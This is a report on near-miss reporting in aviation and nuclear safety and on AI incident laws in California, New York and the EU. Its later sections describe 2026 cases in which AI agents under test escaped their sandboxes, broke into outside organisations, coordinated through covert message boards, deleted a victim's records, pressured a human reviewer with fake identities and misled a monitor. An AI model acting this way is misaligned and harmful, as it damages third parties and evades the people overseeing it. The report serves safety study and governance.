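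Another explanation is that some of the ignored near-misses were harmless, and airlines were right to focus on other problems. But people can become used to a dangerous practice because it has worked so far. Pilots landing at Burbank, California, had used a steep, fast approach they called a "slam dunk" without trouble, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. On 5 March 2000 a Southwest Airlines 737 landed after such an approach, ran through a metal barrier at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

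Airlines learned from near-misses that resembled past accidents, but missed the danger in kinds of event that had not yet hurt anyone. Developers of new technology have to recognise the danger in such events, because a new design has no past accidents to compare them with.

### Before and after Denmark's reporting law

The study of airlines covers what happened after near-misses, but not whether a reporting system was the cause. Establishing that would require comparing organisations before and after they introduced such a system, ideally alongside similar organisations that did not. The closest case is Danish air traffic control, which the IAEA described in 2012 from an account by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. This case also concerns normal operation.

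In 2000 Danish controllers rarely reported that two aircraft had flown too close together, because the authorities had punished colleagues with fines or suspended licences. Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic and many more reports. The head of the Danish controllers' association said on national television that controllers were keeping quiet out of fear, and that safety was suffering. Parliament took up the matter and unanimously passed a law in May 2001. It works as follows:

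- Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must report certain events, and can be fined if they do not.
- Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and from discipline at work. This does not apply to accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- Reports are confidential, and it is an offence to reveal who sent them.
- The aviation regulator publishes statistics twice a year, without identifying details.

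The system started on 15 August 2001, and controllers sent in 20 reports within a day. In the first year they sent 980, compared with 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from types of event that controllers had not previously had to report. Incidents in which aircraft came too close together give a fairer comparison, because controllers had always had to report them. Those reports rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years after the change.

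The threat of punishment had evidently kept people quiet, but immunity was not the only change. Naviair, which employs the controllers, wrote to each of them in support of the system and held briefings to answer their doubts. Failing to report also now carried a fine. Denmark did not test these changes separately, so any of them could explain part of the increase.

The figures also do not show whether flying became safer. The IAEA cites an American nuclear utility that cut its "consequential errors" by 98% within 18 months, from 3.4 to 0.07 per 10,000 working hours, and says a focus on low-level events and near-misses directly contributed to this. But the IAEA chose the example to illustrate good practice, and the utility may have changed other things at the same time. Without a similar utility for comparison, nobody can tell how much the reports contributed.

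### More danger or more candour

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose that Danish controllers had 100 close calls in one year and reported 15 of them, and two years later had 60 and reported 45. Reports would have tripled while close calls fell by 40%. A journalist who saw only the reports would think that flying had become more dangerous, and the Danish press did take the first actual statistics as a sign that flying was unsafe. According to the IAEA account, managers should expect this, because the safest companies may at first look the worst.

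A company can measure what share of near-misses people report by counting some events from instrument recordings. If radar records contain 40 close calls and controllers reported 30 of them, the share is 75%, and the company can track whether it rises or falls. Test teams are often well equipped to do this because test vehicles and new plants carry extra instruments. They could search the recordings for unexpected rolls, trips or pressure changes and count how many had a matching report.

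Automatic counts don't depend on people being candid, but people can still disagree about what the counts mean. In an example from Georgetown University, a tracking system at four American airports counted how often in one month two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
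|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |

No aircraft collided. The researchers asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous than the others or just better at moving aircraft safely in a small space. The university states that near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but on these figures Atlanta's rate was slightly lower. Memphis had by far the highest rate, but based on only five events. Someone would need to review those five to find out whether a controller had the aircraft in view each time or whether they missed each other by luck.

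### What makes people report

The best evidence on fear of blame comes from Denmark. Danish law protects people who report from their employers as well as from the authorities, which would suit test pilots better than NASA's confidential system. The Danish reports are also confidential but not anonymous, so investigators know who sent each one and can ask what happened.

Protection from punishment needs limits that people know in advance. The IAEA recommends a set of questions by the psychologist James Reason: whether the person intended the act and its result, whether they had taken drugs or alcohol, whether they knowingly broke a workable procedure, and whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same. If the colleague would have, punishment makes little sense, since the next person in the job is likely to make the same mistake. The IAEA also warns that a manager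 can lose the staff's trust by asking "Who did that?" instead of "How did that happen?" This advice is based on experience, and the agency gives no measurements of how often managers lose trust this way.

Leaders' priorities also seem to affect how many near-misses an organisation recognises. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes a study that compared records of in-flight problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010 with the agency's priorities at the time. The study found that NASA recognised more near-misses when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the importance of the project. These missions were in operation, but many unmanned spacecraft are one of a kind, so the work has something in common with testing. The space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam struck it during launch, in a period when NASA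 reported few near-misses. Foam had come loose on at least seven earlier launches without destroying a shuttle.

Even willing people may not have time to report or investigate near-misses. Surfing Complexity's *You're missing your near misses* (2025), a blog post about running software, points out that companies can investigate every serious failure because there are few of them, but not every near-miss. Near-misses cause no damage to rank them by, so somebody has to guess which ones have the most to teach. Often only a few people know that a near-miss happened. In hospitals, Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015), in *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*, cited a lack of reports and the absence of a clear definition as obstacles. A nurse who is unsure whether an event counts as a near-miss will probably not take the time to report it.

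Easier forms increase the number of reports, as the web form did at the Indian plant, but more reports are not always more useful. Doctors in drug trials already receive many reports that contain little useful information. Some nuclear plants enter people who report into prize draws, or give awards to the department that reports best. The IAEA lists these incentives as good practice without showing that they improve safety, and a prize for the most reports could easily encourage trivial ones.

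There is less evidence on the effect of feedback. When Naviair introduced its system, controllers asked why they should do more paperwork about situations they had already handled. Naviair responded by investigating every case in which aircraft had come too close and completing a report with recommendations within ten weeks. Its investigators also keep working as controllers, which has helped their credibility with colleagues. People probably report more when they can see what their last report led to, but the Danish figures cannot separate this effect from that of immunity.

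## First proposals and laws on AI incidents, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, researchers called on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to share near-misses. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since created the first legal duties to report AI incidents. Most of these duties apply only after someone has suffered serious harm. A few phrases in each law determine whether the duties also cover events during testing or internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it).

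### Early calls to share incidents

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made one of the first detailed proposals in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, whose 59 contributors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They asked developers to publish case studies of AI incidents, which they defined as "undesired or unexpected behavior by an AI system that causes or could cause harm". The words "could cause" cover near-misses, and nothing in the definition excludes systems still in testing.

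They also explained why companies seldom share such cases. The company that publishes an incident suffers all the harm, such as bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to others. To reduce that harm, they proposed that a neutral third party collect the reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the company's name. NASA does much the same for pilots. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess the name.

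The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and research, had already started the public AI Incident Database. Volunteers and contractors searched public sources for cases where AI had caused harm in the real world. This method can find incidents that people outside the company notice, such as a chatbot insulting its users or a car hitting someone, but it will miss a model's misbehavior in a test if only the company's staff see it.

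The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader scheme for its own monitor of news reports. It uses "AI incident" for cases where harm has occurred and "AI hazard" for cases where harm has not occurred but plausibly could. Hazards therefore include near-misses, but also general warnings about a danger.

But the monitor sorts news articles, which may leave out harm that occurred. In August 2026 it processed a story in which EU officials warned that AI models had escaped from their test environments. It labelled the story a hazard because the article mentioned no actual harm, according to the OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

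### What experts thought in 2023

For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Of the 92 people invited from such companies, universities and civil society, 51 answered. One of the survey's 50 statements was that the companies should report accidents and near-misses to the appropriate government bodies and to each other. On average, respondents agreed with this statement and with all the others. Agreement reached 98% for a few measures, including risk assessments before release.

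When people agree with everything on a list, their answers are weak evidence about any one item. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and more than two in five of those invited did not reply. The statement on near-misses did not specify which ones a company would have to report or how quickly, so legislators had to settle both points.

### Danger before release

Most safety policies at leading AI companies centred on pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to users. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that this was not enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that testing before sale suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company:

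- **Theft.** A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, and testing it before release does little to prevent that.
- **Misuse by staff.** Employees could use a model for their own ends before anyone outside knows that it exists.
- **The model's own actions.** A model that pursues goals nobody intended could sabotage research, copy its weights to another computer or manipulate people into helping it. This could happen even during training.

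Theft is the hardest of these risks to remove. A company can withdraw the model to end misuse by customers and stop internal use to end misuse by staff, but somebody could still steal the weights.

METR wanted companies to keep their pre-deployment tests but look for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to monitor that use, secure the model weights, publish their policies for handling these risks, and protect whistleblowers better.

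The argument is similar to the one for tightening nuclear rules at fuel loading rather than when a utility starts to sell electricity. Fuel loading happens at a known time, but an AI model becomes more capable gradually during training, so regulators would have to choose when to tighten the rules. METR gave no examples of actual harm in 2025, and a sceptic could have called the third risk speculative. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 removed much of that doubt.

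### A blocked escape

A hypothetical incident helps to compare the laws. A company is testing an unreleased model on ordinary programming work. The model finds an employee's password in a log file and uses it to start copying its own weights to a server outside the company. A firewall blocks the transfer, and an engineer discovers the attempt the next morning.

This is a near-miss, because the firewall prevented an escape that could have led to serious harm. In one variation, the model also deletes the log entries that recorded what it did. In the other, the firewall fails and the copy gets out, but nobody is hurt.

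### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
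2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

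None of the four definitions requires the model to be on the market, and the state's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. Events during testing and internal deployment can therefore count, but three of the four definitions require actual harm.

The company would not have to report the blocked escape. It would not have to report the successful one either, unless someone died or was injured or a catastrophe followed. If the model had deleted the log entries, the company might have to report even the blocked attempt under the fourth definition. The duty would then depend on whether the model hid its actions, not on how close it came to escaping. If spies stole the weights, the company would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe, although theft was the first danger on METR's list.

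Legislators deliberately narrowed the bill's definition of an incident. Some categories now cover only incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. This makes the reporting duty clearer and keeps the number of reports down, but it also means the state will learn of most dangerous faults only after they have hurt someone.

The fourth definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often run such tests to find out whether a model can deceive them. A deception in one of these tests is no more a near-miss than a lamp failing in a lamp test, and the state would learn little from a report on each one. But the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so a company should not be able to rely on it if a model deceives the company during a test of programming skills.

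The company still has to judge whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A team that wants to release the model might consider a single deleted log entry trivial, while an outsider might find it alarming.

A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

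### Other duties in California

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. METR had asked for openness about internal use. However, the law does not require a list of events, so the blocked escape would appear only if the company had included it in an assessment and considered it important enough to summarise.

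These companies must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. It could therefore enforce a promise in the framework to record every near-miss and review it before release, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making that promise.

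The fine is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to the large companies. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they do not.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. There are so few large developers that details could identify the company involved, so the office may have to leave out much of what other companies could learn from.

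The law also bars companies from punishing employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large companies must let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on their reports. An engineer in California who reports a small fault might not be able to show that it pointed to a substantial danger, whereas Danish law protects air traffic controllers who report ordinary close calls.

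### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Companies do not have to report anything under the law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

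The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exception for evaluations, so the results for the blocked escape and both variations are the same as under California's law.

The main difference is the reporting deadline. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators instead secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

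The second change may matter more. Suppose an engineer finds the deleted log entries on 1 March 2027, and the company needs until 22 March to confirm that the model deceived it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 22 March and has until 6 April to report it. In New York, if the log entries alone justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report would be due on 4 March. Sponsors of drug trials may be able to gain time as the Californian company could.

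New York also sets higher fines for repeated violations, up to $3 million for each one after the first. Large developers must send the same summaries on internal use, but they can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state agrees.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act does not mention near-misses, but the office might be able to add them without new legislation. A company would probably challenge such a rule, because legislators chose a definition based mostly on harm. Wiley also notes that state laws like this one conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal approach.

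### Near-misses in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced of these. Developers of the most advanced models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

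The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights. A company that signed would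 therefore have to report the successful escape even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires companies to consider near-misses when they identify a model's risks. They must also reassess their safety framework if a near-miss suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks.

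The blocked escape could well require such a reassessment. If the company then changed its framework, it would have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days and explain what had changed and why, so the office might learn of the near-miss that way. It might never learn of it if the company decided its framework was already adequate.

The duty to reassess also covers near-misses with "similar models", which could include a competitor's. A company can act on those near-misses only if it hears about them, and the duty does not require the competitor to disclose them.

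The code gives a practical reason to keep records early. Information about what led up to a serious incident is often scattered, and it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company notices the incident. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts that companies can rely on this yet, writing in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

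### Does the AI Act apply to tests?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions, as *Hugging-Face-Hack* from the German technology site Hardwareluxx explains. One of the Act's introductory recitals also suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model is exempt, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

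The code, by contrast, covers the whole life of a model, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law behind it, so a company could argue that it had promised to manage risks during testing without accepting that the Commission could fine it for failing to do so.

Lawyers who read the Act narrowly say it does not apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened when an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

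On the official's reading, the law does not cover the blocked escape. It would have applied if the firewall had failed and the model had then disrupted a European company. The developer would have taken the same precautions in both cases, so the Commission's powers would depend partly on luck.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). This broader theory could also cover near-misses, because a company makes that mistake before anything escapes. It is also harder to reconcile with an exemption for research.

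The Commission could also invoke the exception for real-world tests, arguing that a model that reaches the open internet is acting in the real world, whatever its developer planned. The company could reply that somebody must deliberately set up a test under real-world conditions for it to count as one.

| | Event during a test | Event during internal deployment | Event without harm | First report |
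|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | counts, except deception that the test was designed to elicit | counts | only deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | same as California | counts | same as California | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act | disputed; the Commission says it counts if the model gets out and affects the EU market | mostly exempt if purely internal | generally no | without undue delay |
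| EU code of practice | included, but the Act's exemption may limit enforcement | included, with the same limit | serious cybersecurity breaches; other near-misses may require an internal review | 2 to 15 days |
| OECD monitor (not a law) | counts if the news covers it | counts if the news covers it | recorded as a hazard | none |

### The Commission's inquiries

Officials said in late July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

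The Commission soon sent its first requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, which it did not name. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

In October the inquiry turned to the two companies' incidents, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of the models. Among other things, it asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

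Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission had also asked whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. The answer matters a great deal under the official's reading of the Act. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with $50 billion in sales, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The larger fine gives companies more reason to obey the Act, but also more reason to dispute whether it applies to tests. If they won, EU legislators would probably have to amend the Act before the AI Office could demand reports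 on what happens during testing.

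## AI testing incidents and their disclosure in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Within two weeks Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed incidents from their own tests, and more cases became public in September. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They acted outside the limits of their tests, and several of these incidents had real victims.

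Such tests usually leave a transcript of what the model wrote and which commands it ran. The transcript records a model's mistake as it happens, whereas a reactor operator who opens the wrong valve can keep quiet about it. Most of these events still went unnoticed for weeks or months, because nobody had read the transcripts or because people who saw a warning did not pass it on.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

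OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. By then OpenAI staff had seen parts of the same behaviour three times, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate tests left each other information. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
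- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July responders investigated an internal service that had crashed under the agents' heavy use. They found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI told the company that makes the software about the flaw.

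The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another route to the internet and built a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The corrective action dealt only with the fault that had occurred, as it had at Three Mile Island 2.

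All three events were precursors. The June and July events were also near-misses for the outside world, because the damage OpenAI found was to its own systems. The May event is harder to classify. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face accounts, though OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

OpenAI also had software that monitors the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

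### What OpenAI told outsiders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

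The public account came in three stages. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and gave preliminary findings, but did not mention the earlier warnings. A week later it added that the agents had used four accounts on other services, and clarified that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) noted that this update ran to seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time. The missed warnings appeared in the technical report of 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure.

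METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report the same day. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Responders to the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they cannot.

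These rules address the decision of 27 June most directly. The on-call staff had identified the test and seen the message board, so they knew what the agents were doing, but they had no rule that such behaviour was enough to stop a test even if nothing had broken.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On 27 July it notified the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

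All three incidents had victims, so they were more serious than near-misses. The earliest dated from April. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

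The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents occurred in six of them. A reader of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find events this rare, and Anthropic used AI to search the whole set.

That search missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that also had internet access but had not been part of the first scan. One of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened its search:

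1. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.
2. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts.
3. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done this by hand. At one minute per transcript, the second stage alone would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work.

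The method still depends on what the reviewers tell the software to look for. The first scan could discard an event that left no sign of internet access, such as an agent hiding a mistake inside the company's own systems. The reviewing model can also be misled. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the worst transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the tested model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. Checking that statement against independent data would have been safer.

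### What Anthropic corrected

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and wrote that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the targets were real. It also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

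The July account described the behaviour of the newest of the three models as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic later restarted that model from several points in the transcript, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. The original outcome may have been luck rather than evidence that the model was safe.

The second account also records that one model deleted records belonging to a victim, which the first account had not mentioned.

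Anthropic explained that it had rushed its first analysis to disclose the incidents promptly. This was reasonable, because the affected companies needed to repair their systems and other developers needed to know what to look for. But anyone who read only the July account would have had too favourable a view of the models. A company that publishes quickly should give its corrections as much prominence as its first account.

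### Nineteen actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. Within about an hour, the team had stopped all related tests and isolated the machines. The team published its findings on 4 August in AISI's *Incident Report*.

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it.

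AISI found no resulting harm, so the incident was mostly a near-miss. However, the agent had contacted real people, and some of its actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It also noted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). But the 19 actions were not independent, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

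In AISI's testing, 8% of runs were affected, a far higher share than Anthropic's six in 141,006. Most of the difference is probably because AISI was running a single difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's total included a wide range of tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

A second outside tester disclosed its own cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

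### Misconfigured tests and a shared tester

An outside company, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it until the July review.

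The January incident was a precursor to the other three, but it was found last. If someone had read the transcript at the time and checked the connection, Anthropic and Irregular could probably have corrected the fault before the next incident in April.

Faults in the tasks also contributed to the incidents. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that rarely gives up is more likely to look for a way around the rules when it cannot succeed within them.

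Better tasks would not have prevented every incident, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even though they had all the instructions they needed. A useful report should therefore cover both the model's behaviour and the state of the test, including whether the task had a permitted solution and what the model could access. If it covers only the behaviour, the next team may run the same faulty test with a different model.

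A tester that works with several developers can spread such a fault among them, but it could also warn them all. AISI found the problem with models from two companies in one set of runs, and told both companies. A commercial tester would need its customers' permission, or a contract that allows it, to do the same. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

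### Eighty-four days in Australia

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its older records for other victims. In August it found that on 18 June an internal research model had got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was supposed to use published figures to answer a question about spending on medicines. When the site blocked its requests, the model found a way around the blocks.

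OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI did not discover the event until 11 August, 54 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days checking the facts and finding out what the model had accessed, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says* reported.

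That explanation would justify delaying a full public account, but hardly delaying a warning to the victim. The model had retrieved internal files and credentials and written files to the system, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agency could not change those credentials or inspect those files until it knew about the intrusion. Its own records could also have helped OpenAI establish what happened.

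OpenAI e-mailed its warning about the Medicare breach to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia took five days to pass it to the country's cybersecurity authorities. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that further e-mails and text messages revealed more delays within the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called the notification unacceptable.

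OpenAI apologised and described its models' contact with three other Australian public bodies. At one, the model appears to have downloaded only public material. At another, it was unclear how much the site's owner had meant to make accessible. The company found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, but the intrusion at Services Australia did have a real victim.

### An automatic stop that failed

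On 20 September, one of OpenAI's internal research models got past network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and training continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

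OpenAI has not reported any harm to outsiders, so this was a near-miss. Detection worked far better than in June, when nobody noticed for weeks that agents had reached the Australian site. The failure was in the response to the alert. If OpenAI counted this alert among the most severe, its 30-minute rule should have led responders to pause the training about two hours earlier.

The event also exposed a fault in the stop, a safeguard that other tests might have depended on. Engineers discovered the fault only when they needed the stop to work, as with the missing fuses at Turkey Point 4.

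In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. It had already paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities, as discussed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its most advanced training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

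### Discovery took longer than disclosure

The delays in the main cases can be divided into the time before the tester noticed and the time after.

| Event | From the first intrusion or contact to discovery | From discovery to warning those affected | From discovery to the public account | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days | yes |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | up to about 3 months | 3 days for those it could reach | 6 days | yes |
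| Anthropic's fourth incident | about 7 months | before publication | published in September | yes |
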